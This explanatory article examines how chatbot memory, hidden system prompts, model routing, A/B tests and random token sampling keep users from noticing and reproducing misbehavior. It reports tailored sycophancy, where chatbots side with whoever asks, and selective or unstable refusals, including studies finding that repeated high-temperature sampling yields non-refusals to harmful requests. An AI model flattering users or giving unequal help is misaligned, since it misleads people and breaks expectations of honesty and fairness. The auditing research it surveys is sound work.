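# How Personalization and Sampling Variability Hide Misbehavior in Deployed AI Models

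## How a chatbot answer is produced and how users come to notice problems

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which a company has trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies test their models before release, but no test covers everything that hundreds of millions of people will later ask. Some faults become apparent only when users compare their answers and see a pattern.

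That comparison is easiest when a system gives everyone the same answer to the same question, which chatbots often don't do. Two people who type the same words can get different replies because the product holds different information about each of them. Chance also plays a part in producing each reply, so one person can get different replies by typing the same words twice.

Suppose two friends, Maya and Jonas, booked a holiday flat together. Jonas pulled out a week before the trip, and they have quarrelled about the deposit ever since. They write a neutral account of the dispute, calling Maya A and Jonas B, and each pastes the same text into the same chatbot. It tells Maya that B should pay half the deposit, but tells Jonas that A would do better to let it go. The chatbot may be flattering its users, or the two answers may differ only by chance.

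### From the screen to the answer

Maya and Jonas both use the chat interface, the public app or website. Developers and most testers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. The model receives different text through the chat interface than through the API.

In the chat interface, the product adds other text to Maya's message before sending it to the model. The resulting text, called the context, usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or developer that the user usually cannot see. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps. It supplies current facts about the company's products and encourages certain behavior, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to this text do not apply to the API,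 so someone testing the model there can be examining a different set-up from the one the public uses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for the models behind ChatGPT, separates "system" messages, which OpenAI writes, from "developer" messages, which usually come from a business building on its models. Here, "system prompt" refers to both, since users may be unaware of either.

The product may also add memory, which is text it stores about a user and brings into later conversations. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved details, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are the user's written guidance on how the chatbot should respond. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the product selects whatever seems relevant to the question and that what it remembers can change over time. Memory is one form of personalization, which is any use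 of information about a user, such as past chats, profile or location, to shape the answer. Jonas's context might include a note that he is short of money this spring, and Maya's might include three earlier chats in which she complained about unreliable friends. Neither of them typed this information into the question or sees the text that the product put together.

Next, software called a router may choose which model answers. It can send some requests, for instance, to a slower model that works through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 ChatGPT was using a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to particular models. From March 2026, paying users who reached their usage limit on one model got answers from a smaller one. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT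 and restricts free users* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI gave free users a weaker default model and gave paying users a slider for how much effort goes into a reply. If Maya pays and Jonas doesn't, their identical question may have gone to different models.

The model then produces the answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, describes the procedure. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It scores each one as a candidate for the next token, based on everything in the context so far, and a further calculation turns the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then picks a token. In most chatbots it picks at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. The chosen token joins the context, and the process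 repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose the answer so far reads "The friend who cancelled should", and the model gives "pay" a probability of 55 percent and "offer" 30 percent. The decoder may draw "pay" in one run, which leads to a verdict against the friend, and "offer" in another, which leads to a proposed compromise. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single draw near the start can change the advice. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible passages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no chance of appearing, but many sensible ones remain. When a question has one well-known answer, such as the capital of France, nearly all the probability falls on the same few tokens and repeated answers agree in substance, whereas advice about a quarrel can vary much more.

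Some models also generate a chain of thought before the visible reply, and users see at most a summary of this reasoning. It consists of tokens too, so two runs can diverge before the first word of the reply appears.

Testing a chatbot through its API can give a poor picture of what the public receives. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) put the same questions to models through the API and through the logged-in accounts of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla 93 percent of the time through the API and 35 percent of the time through user accounts. The gap can't be attributed to memory alone, because the system prompt and other product features also differ.

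### Two kinds of variation

Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers when the same user sends the same question again under the same settings. For example, Jonas might paste the account into ten new chats and get "pay" four times and "let it go" six times.

User-to-user variation is the difference between users' answers to the same question that remains after averaging out run-to-run variation. To see it, both friends would have to repeat the question many times. Suppose that over thousands of repetitions, Maya's account gives "pay" 75 percent of the time and Jonas's gives it 30 percent of the time. Each account still produces both answers, but the 45-point gap comes from a difference between the accounts, so more repetition would not remove it.

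Maya and Jonas can't tell from a single pair of answers whether the difference comes from personalization or random sampling. With those rates, they would get opposite answers in 60 percent of such comparisons (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). If the product instead treated them exactly alike and each account got "pay" half the time, they would still get opposite answers in 50 percent of comparisons. The disagreement they noticed is therefore nearly as likely when the product treats them alike as when it treats them differently.

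Two runs that appear to use the same settings can also differ because the provider changed the product between them. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the time one of its models spent thinking at the "Extended" setting, and it restored the earlier level on February 4. A user who compared an answer from December with one from late January was comparing two versions of the product, even if the menu showed the same setting for both.

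### What counts as misbehavior

Personalization is meant to give users different answers, so a difference alone is not a fault. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a harmless example, in which a user who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a different lunch suggestion. Misbehavior here means conduct that violates the provider's stated rules or users' reasonable expectations.

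The first half of that definition is easier to apply because some providers have written down their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one reason for publishing them, which is that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. Under these rules, a chatbot may adapt its tone and style to hints from the context, including a user's history, but not its truthfulness or objectivity, unless someone with the authority to do so explicitly instructs it to. For example, a chatbot may give Jonas short, blunt replies if he likes them, but it may not change the facts to suit him.

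OpenAI also requires its models to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar cases. In its example, a user's proof of the Pythagorean theorem earns a grade of 5 out of 5 under the name Mike. If the identical proof earns 4.5 under the name Maria, the model has broken the rule.

Written rules leave gaps. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which covers the model's behavior but not the whole product around it. The Model Spec also gives developers a great deal of freedom. For example, OpenAI generally lets a business instruct the model to argue one side of a political question, though some kinds of deliberate deception breach its usage policies. A user who didn't know about the instruction and expected a neutral answer would still have fair grounds for complaint, so the definition includes reasonable expectations. These are vaguer than written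 rules, and people will disagree about some cases.

Two kinds of misbehavior serve as running examples because both can depend on who is asking. The first, tailored sycophancy, is agreement or flattery that fits what the system knows or infers about a particular user. An example would be a chatbot that favors Maya in the deposit dispute on her phone and Jonas on his, when nothing relevant to the quarrel explains the difference. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and should act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for criticism.

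Selective refusal means refusing help or giving weaker help to some users, or on some topics, while giving full help in comparable cases. Suppose Maya asks for a formal letter demanding the money and gets a full draft. Jonas asks for a letter rejecting the demand and gets two thin paragraphs and a suggestion to see a lawyer. Because he got an answer, he may never suspect that he got less help than Maya. Some unequal treatment is deliberate. OpenAI allows its rules to vary with a user's age, so it may intend for a chatbot to refuse a 15-year-old's request that it would grant to an adult.

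### How users find faults together

Before chatbots were common, users caught faults in other software by sharing what they had seen. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 such cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, including one in which Twitter users tested whether the site's automatic picture cropping favored white faces over Black ones. They describe a process in which users notice a problem, raise awareness of it, test explanations and reach some kind of remedy, though many cases stop early. They argue that ordinary users can find problems that formal testing misses, because they bring situations and backgrounds that the testers did not think of.

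In informal cross-user detection, users discover chatbot misbehavior without a planned study. They notice odd answers, share them, try to reproduce them, and attribute them to a cause. Personalization and sampling variability interfere with all four steps.

To catch a fault in a chatbot, someone must first notice that an answer is odd. Answers vary from run to run, and most people ask a question only once, so they are likely to miss a fault that appears in one answer out of fifty. Answers also vary from user to user, which hides some faults from the people they affect, because an answer that flatters a user seems sensible to that user.

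The user then shares the answer as a screenshot or a link. Answers vary from run to run, so others see only one of the possible answers, and people tend to post the strange ones. Answers also vary between users, and part of the explanation for that is in the sender's account, where others can't see it. ChatGPT can list some of the remembered material it used for a reply, but OpenAI omits that list from conversations shared through a link.

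Other people then try to reproduce the answer by sending the same question. Because of run-to-run variation, a failed attempt may only reflect a different random draw, and a successful one may be a coincidence. There is also user-to-user variation. Each person's memory, settings and subscription plan go into the request, so they are not really repeating the original. ChatGPT users can remove part of this difference by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. Their answers can still differ because of the random draw or because a different model responds.

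The last step, attributing the pattern to a cause, is the hardest for outsiders. Answers vary from run to run, so a pattern in a handful of them can arise by chance alone. Differences between users are hard to trace because memory, a hidden instruction, the router and the model's training can all produce the same visible difference.

Users have few ways to check how an answer was produced. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Asking the chatbot is not much help either. OpenAI, for example, instructs its models to keep the text of system messages private by default.

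Users therefore need to know whether differing answers come from a fault, chance or intended adaptation. Maya and Jonas could tell these apart if they could run enough comparisons. If the difference were pure chance, the average gap between their answers would shrink toward zero as they repeated the question. If it were intended adaptation, the gap would persist because of something relevant to the quarrel, such as an old chat in which Jonas mentioned that he had cancelled because his mother was in hospital. With tailored sycophancy, the gap would also persist, but only because of which of the two was asking.

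The categories can overlap. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand runs is misbehaving, even though users receive that advice at random.

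## Why the same question gets different answers on different runs

Suppose Jonas asks the chatbot for a letter rejecting Maya's demand, and it refuses. He opens a new chat, pastes the same request and gets a full draft, although nothing about his account or settings has changed. This can happen because chatbots are designed to pick their words partly at random. It can also happen because the servers that run them round their arithmetic a little differently from one moment to the next, a side effect of serving many people at once.

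### Deliberate sampling

The model's score for a candidate token can be any positive or negative number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As Hydari and Iqbal set it out, the probability of token *i* is

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub>/T</sup> + e<sup>z<sub>2</sub>/T</sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>K</sub>/T</sup>)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the token's score, *e* is about 2.718, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The formula divides every score by T, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and makes the leading token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

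Three tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose the chatbot is about to start its reply to Jonas, and only these three have any real chance of coming first:

| First token | What it would open | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | The letter | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "Sorry" | A refusal | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "Before" | A question about the facts | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

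At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "Sorry" is 2.72/11.11, or 24.5 percent. Halving the temperature doubles every exponent and lowers that probability to 11.7 percent. Jonas would therefore get a refusal about one time in four at the first setting and less than one time in eight at the second, even though the model and its scores are the same. If "Sorry" had the highest score, lowering the temperature would make refusals more common.

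The decoder then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Here", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Sorry", and anything higher gives "Before".

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold *p*, then rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *p* at 0.85 and a temperature of 1, "Here" and "Sorry" together pass the threshold, so "Before" is dropped and the chance of a refusal rises to 26.9 percent. At temperature 0.5, "Here" passes the threshold alone, so the chance of a refusal falls to zero.

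At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Most providers set the temperature to 1 by default, as Yagubyan notes in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026).

### How an early token settles the rest

When "Sorry" has a 24.5 percent chance of being the first word, some users get the whole letter and others get none of it, because the first word affects which words are likely to follow. After "Sorry", the most probable next words are an apology and a reason for declining, while after "Here" they are "is a draft".

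*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives evidence that refusals work this way. Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training usually continued safely when the researchers started its output with one of these phrases. In the Llama and Gemma models they examined, safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones.

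The token that decides the answer can also come later and look trivial. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, swapped in other probable tokens at each position, and generated many new endings. Most swaps changed little, but some, including a few at punctuation marks, led to a different answer. In one trivia question, the correct actress was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which nearly every ending named the wrong one.

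In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often chance changes a refusal. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got inconsistent treatment, such as a refusal in one run and partial or full help in another. The inconsistency was concentrated where the rules are unclear. It was highest for requests involving copyrighted text and very low for requests about self-harm.

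Temperature affected the results. With the temperature fixed at 1, changing only the seed altered the outcome for 13 to 24 percent of requests. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models at temperature 2, well above the usual default. The models kept 92 percent of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. But when the researchers drew ten answers to each refused request, 14.5 to 38 percent of the requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

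Larsen's results at temperature zero are harder to explain, because 5 to 12 percent of requests still changed outcome between runs even though sampling isn't random at that setting. Some of this variation was noise from the AI model he used to label the answers, and the rest probably came from the tested model's arithmetic.

### Rounding and other people's traffic

Computers usually store numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

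A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers to produce each score, and the order of the additions can affect the score's last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order varies. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many people are using the service, so Jonas's request may go through in a small batch at four in the morning and a large one at noon. Other users' traffic therefore changes the last digits of his scores, even though none of their text enters his conversation.

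A system is batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines says nearly all services lack this property, and that this is why their answers vary. A server given the same set of requests would repeat its answers, but no user controls the whole set. The company rejects the more popular explanation that the parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got the same result every time.

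Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the effects of rerunning and batching on a small open model. They had it choose a token at 32,640 points in a set of texts. Running the same texts again, one at a time, changed none of the choices. Running them in batches of 32 changed 62, or 0.19 percent, and in every case the top two scores had been almost tied. In a related model, batching altered more than half of the gaps between the top two scores for texts of 384 tokens in batches of eight, but none for texts of 512 tokens, so a test that used only the longer texts would have missed the effect.

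Thinking Machines tested how such small changes affect whole answers. Its engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, with its separate reasoning mode off. They set the temperature to zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 must have split further after that, because the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions. When the engineers replaced the calculations with batch-invariant ones, which run more slowly, all 1,000 answers were the same.

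The experiment isolates the effect of batching well, since greedy decoding involves no random sampling and the fix removed all the variation. It does not show that batching changes answers in ways that matter to users, because Queens is part of New York City and answers naming either one are compatible.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work saved from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these choices can also change the scores, sometimes even in modes designed to prevent this variation.

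Rounding still matters when the temperature is above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alongside varying sets of other prompts and recorded the probability of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. In Jonas's case, such a shift would slightly move the boundary at 0.665 between "Here" and "Sorry". If the decoder drew the same random number twice and that number was very close to the boundary, Jonas could get the letter once and the refusal the next time.

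### Reasoning models and agents

Longer answers have more points where two runs can diverge. If each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of flipping, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one flip 85 percent of the time. Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, often produce many thousands of tokens.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports tests of four open models, using greedy decoding, on 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it chose a different word and the two answers diverged. Near-ties like this were common in reasoning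 models.

With the usual 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or almost three problems. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for a model that does not write out long reasoning. Part of that difference may come from the token limits, which Yuan and colleagues set at 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. On a larger set of math problems, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere. With a 32-bit format, which rounds far less but doubles memory use and running time, only 2.2 percent did.

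Agents add a second way for differences to grow. An agent is a system in which the model can use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and decide what to do next from the results. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer service agent handling a refund, a few different tokens can make the agent pass the case to a human instead of looking up the order. From then on, the model has different information in each run. Tool results can also vary because a web page or database may change between runs.

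Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software problems. For one agent at temperature 1, two runs of the same task first differed at the fifth token, at the median. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, delayed the median first difference to the 56th token but did not prevent runs from differing.

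In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. A single pair can't prove that the choice of verb decided the outcome, but it shows how early two runs can diverge before one fails and the other succeeds.

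Agents often take different routes to the same goal. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models, all since superseded, 200 questions that required looking things up, and ran each question ten times. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different routes, or sequences of actions, per question. They were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on questions where they took at most two routes, but only 41 to 65 percent of the time where they took four or more. This is largely because the harder questions, where users most need to compare answers, produced more variation.

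### Trying to reproduce a screenshot

Suppose Jonas posts a screenshot of the refusal, and a stranger whose account and settings match his sends the same request. By the table's probabilities for temperature 1, the stranger has a 75.5 percent chance of seeing something other than a refusal. If three such people try once each, there is a 43 percent chance that none of them gets a refusal. They might decide that Jonas made it up or left out part of the conversation, although he posted exactly what he saw. The rarer an answer is, the more attempts they are likely to need to reproduce it.

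A tester who set the temperature to zero through the API to remove the randomness would miss the problem in this example. "Here" has the highest score, so greedy decoding would produce the letter every time, while the chatbot, running at temperature 1, would still refuse about a quarter of the people using it.

Looking for the same wording would not work either. In the Feynman experiment, two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8 percent of the time, even at temperature zero. Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. Even when the agents used the same tools in the same order, their final messages matched exactly less than 5 percent of the time. People who want to confirm Jonas's report have to compare the model's behavior in each answer, such as whether it refused, and they may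 disagree about borderline cases.

A screenshot of an answer doesn't show the random numbers used to generate it or the size of the batch in which the server processed it. If the model used tools, a screenshot of the final message also leaves out those steps. In Yagubyan's tests, when runs differed in their tool use, the first difference came within the first two steps 60 percent of the time.

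## How personalization and product settings change the answer for each user

The stranger who tried to reproduce Jonas's refusal had an account and settings that matched his. In practice, no two users' accounts and settings match exactly. Users can inspect and switch off some of the layers that cause these differences, but they can't see others.

### What the product stores about each user

Custom instructions are the easiest layer to inspect, because the user writes them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked ChatGPT users to copy out the custom instructions form, which in 2025 had fields for the user's occupation, the traits ChatGPT should have, and anything else it should know. If Jonas once wrote that he wanted blunt answers and then forgot, the model still receives that instruction with his question about the deposit.

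Memory is harder to keep track of. OpenAI describes one setting for saved memories, which it defines as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and another that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. A user can turn on both, saved memories alone, or neither.

That definition doesn't match how most saved memories are created. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them. The files held 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". They found a request for only 84 entries, or 4 percent, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent unasked. Other OpenAI documentation states that ChatGPT may save useful details without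 a request.

A keyword search would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share may be somewhat below 96 percent. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a search that also allowed for misspellings and covered four languages. In its data from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, more than 95 percent of entries still had no matching request.

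The content of these entries could affect advice. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52 percent of them, such as a note that a user fears failure when making major career decisions. They judged that 84 percent of the entries followed directly from what the user had written. In the health-related chats that Zaman and Hoque studied, memory tended to record a passing symptom as a lasting trait. Similarly, one complaint about rent could become a lasting note that Jonas has money problems, and he would have no reason to suspect that the note was affecting an answer about a holiday flat.

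Users also differ in how much the product has stored about them. Garimella counted 12,112 memories in data from more than 1,200 users in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* Only 766 of those users had any memories, with an average of about 16 each. When two people compare answers, one may therefore have a stored profile while the other has none.

The data in both memory studies predate June 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that learns from many conversations and combines them into a picture of the user. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, ChatGPT also writes a summary that users can read and correct, in addition to listing the sources behind a personalized answer. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory*, a guide checked against OpenAI's help pages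 in September 2026, notes that the summary may omit details and sources that memory can use, and that some controls may be missing depending on the user's plan and region.

OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove the fact from anywhere else it appears, such as archived chats, files and connected apps. These changes can take time to reach the whole system. If Jonas deletes a memory and asks his question again a minute later, the new answer may still draw on it.

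Many people never open the settings. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users in spring 2025 and found that 68 percent did not know that the product stored memories. Even among users who already had stored memories, 55 percent did not know.

Asking the chatbot what information it has about a user is unreliable too. The same researchers had 400 ChatGPT users ask, "What is my name?" Of the 251 who had entered their name in the settings, 97 got a reply that ChatGPT did not know it. Of the 149 who had not, 36 got a name anyway, and it was wrong for 15 of them. A chatbot's account of how a user's history shaped its advice deserves even less trust, because a name is about the simplest fact to check.

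### What the provider decides

A request can include information about a user that the user never wrote in any chat. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues cite a blog post that reproduced text ChatGPT had gathered about a user on an expensive plan. The text gave the user's apparent country, with a warning that a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) could make this wrong. It also counted how many of the user's messages were "good interaction quality" and how many were bad. A user comparing answers with a friend probably wouldn't think to compare these counts.

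The subscription plan also limits which models and settings a user can reach. Even two users on the same plan can be routed to different models. For instance, if Maya sounds more upset than Jonas, the router may send her message to the model that handles signs of distress. Providers can also route by account or session without announcing it, and they generally do not show in the chat interface which exact model version produced an answer.

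Trials are the hardest layer to detect from outside. In an A/B test, a provider gives a new version to a random share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. Suppose a provider tries a more agreeable model on 5 percent of accounts, and 20 friends compare answers. On average, one of them has the trial version. That person's flattering answers would look like personalization, though nothing about the person caused them. The chance that none of the 20 has it is 36 percent, and the group would then conclude that the reports of flattery online are exaggerated. Gradual releases temporarily have the same effect. During the rollout of OpenAI's new memory system, for example, some accounts could have it before others.

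For ChatGPT, users' view of these layers and control over them are roughly as follows:

| Layer | What the user can see | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The full text | Edit or clear them |
| Saved memories | A list of entries | Delete entries or turn the feature off |
| Details from past chats | A summary that may be incomplete | Correct the summary or turn the feature off |
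| Name and location | Only part of what the product holds | Change the name in the settings, or use a VPN |
| Subscription plan | The name of the plan | Change plans |
| Routing between models | Often not the exact model version | Choose a model where the menu allows it |
| Trials and gradual releases | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Turning off memory therefore makes two accounts more alike, but it doesn't make them identical.

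### Eight hundred users ask the same questions

Wang, Ho and Koyejo, who found the gap in Tesla recommendations, ran the broadest study of how answers vary across real accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants turned personalization on, logged in to their own accounts and pasted in 13 prompts, with instructions to open a new chat for each one. They then copied the answers into a survey.

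Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations on subjects such as films, haircuts, credit cards and neighborhoods in California. Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and two asked whether a described action was ethically acceptable.

The researchers also sent the same prompts many times through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1. These requests were stateless, with no memory, profile or earlier conversation. The answers from real accounts were more varied on all nine recommendation prompts, by all three measures. On the prompt about companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API answers but 35 percent of those from real accounts, and the clothing company Patagonia fell from 91 to 37 percent. Someone testing through the API would have concluded that nearly everyone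 gets the same two suggestions.

The researchers then tried to imitate real accounts with sock puppets, which are artificial accounts or simulated users built to test a system. Before the question, they gave the model either a randomly chosen conversation from a public collection of chats, a conversation on a related subject, or a short invented profile. One profile began with a mayor who wanted to improve public health in a village. Both kinds of conversation produced less variety than the real accounts, while the profiles tended to produce more.

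Simulated users can also give a false picture of which users get which answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, who analyzed the same 800 people, added a line such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to API requests. GPT-4o mini then recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6 percent of simulated white users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, only one got that recommendation. The added line made race far more prominent than it was in real accounts.

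In a further test, Wang, Ho and Koyejo put 514 MMLU questions to GPT-4o mini with ten simulated users who had random chat histories. On 23 percent of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 25 percent. Chance probably explains some of this. If an answer has a 5 percent probability on every run, ten runs have a 60 percent chance of missing it and ten more have a 40 percent chance of including it, so it would look new 24 percent of the time even if the chat histories had no effect. A second batch of ten stateless runs would have shown how many "new" answers to expect from sampling alone.

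The field data have a more basic limit. Each user asked each question only once, so the data cannot separate run-to-run variation from user-to-user variation. The 35 percent figure for Tesla could mean that every account had a 35 percent chance of getting the recommendation, which would be pure run-to-run variation. It could also mean that 35 percent of accounts would always get it and the rest never would, which would be pure user-to-user variation. A second answer from each account would help distinguish these cases, because both answers would include Tesla for about 12 percent of accounts in the first case and 35 percent in the second.

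Random sampling alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 93 to 35 percent, since the API runs also used sampling. But the chat interface's system prompt or sampling settings could have made Tesla less likely for all users, including those with no stored memories.

Even with one answer per person, a study can detect differences between groups, because random sampling should not vary with a user's gender. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found that both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, which is good evidence that something about the user had reached the model. Gemini's recommendations for credit cards and neighborhoods also differed by gender. Most of the differences they tested by race or gender were not statistically significant. These results are consistent with personalization that clearly affects a few subjects but has little average effect by race or gender. They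 are weaker evidence about personalization based on an individual's history, because its effects would average out within such large groups.

Some recommendations that look personalized may not have been tailored to the user. ChatGPT recommended a dating app for queer users to 14 of the 77 queer participants, and no such app appeared in the API runs. But only two of the 60 people to whom it recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, identified as queer men.

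About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, often because they did not want to log in or create an account, so the final group may have been more comfortable with chatbots than most people. The researchers also checked a sample of links to the original chats. Of the 32 usable links, four showed earlier conversation in what should have been a new chat. In those cases, part of the apparent difference between accounts may have come from that earlier conversation.

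### The gap that remains with personalization off

A later audit, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), removed most of the layers of personalization. The Stanford team, which again included Ho and Koyejo, compared the API and the chat interface for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They created new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and kept all accounts with the same provider on the same plan. They also turned off web search and other tools where they could. They sent each question to the API and the interface within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two requests was unlikely to affect the comparison.

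The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard test sets for comparing models, on subjects such as science, arithmetic, common sense, social bias and sycophancy. Each question ran five times through the API and five times through the interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems scored higher through the API overall, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, although some scored higher through the interface on individual benchmarks.

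The largest gap was on the sycophancy benchmark, which is close to Maya and Jonas's situation. It uses posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a flipped version in which the person asking is at fault. A model fails if it sides with the person asking both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6 percent of pairs through the API, but in only 44.2 percent through the chat interface. The average across the seven systems was 79.1 percent through the API and 67.2 percent through chat. An API test would therefore have understated how inclined most of these products were to take the user's side, even before they had any memories of the user to draw on.

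The interface was also less consistent than the API. Repeating a question changed whether the answer was right about once in 32 tries through the API and once in 19 through the interface, which corresponds to test-retest agreement of 96.9 and 94.8 percent. The interface runs rotated among several accounts, so some of the extra disagreement could come from hidden differences between accounts rather than from sampling.

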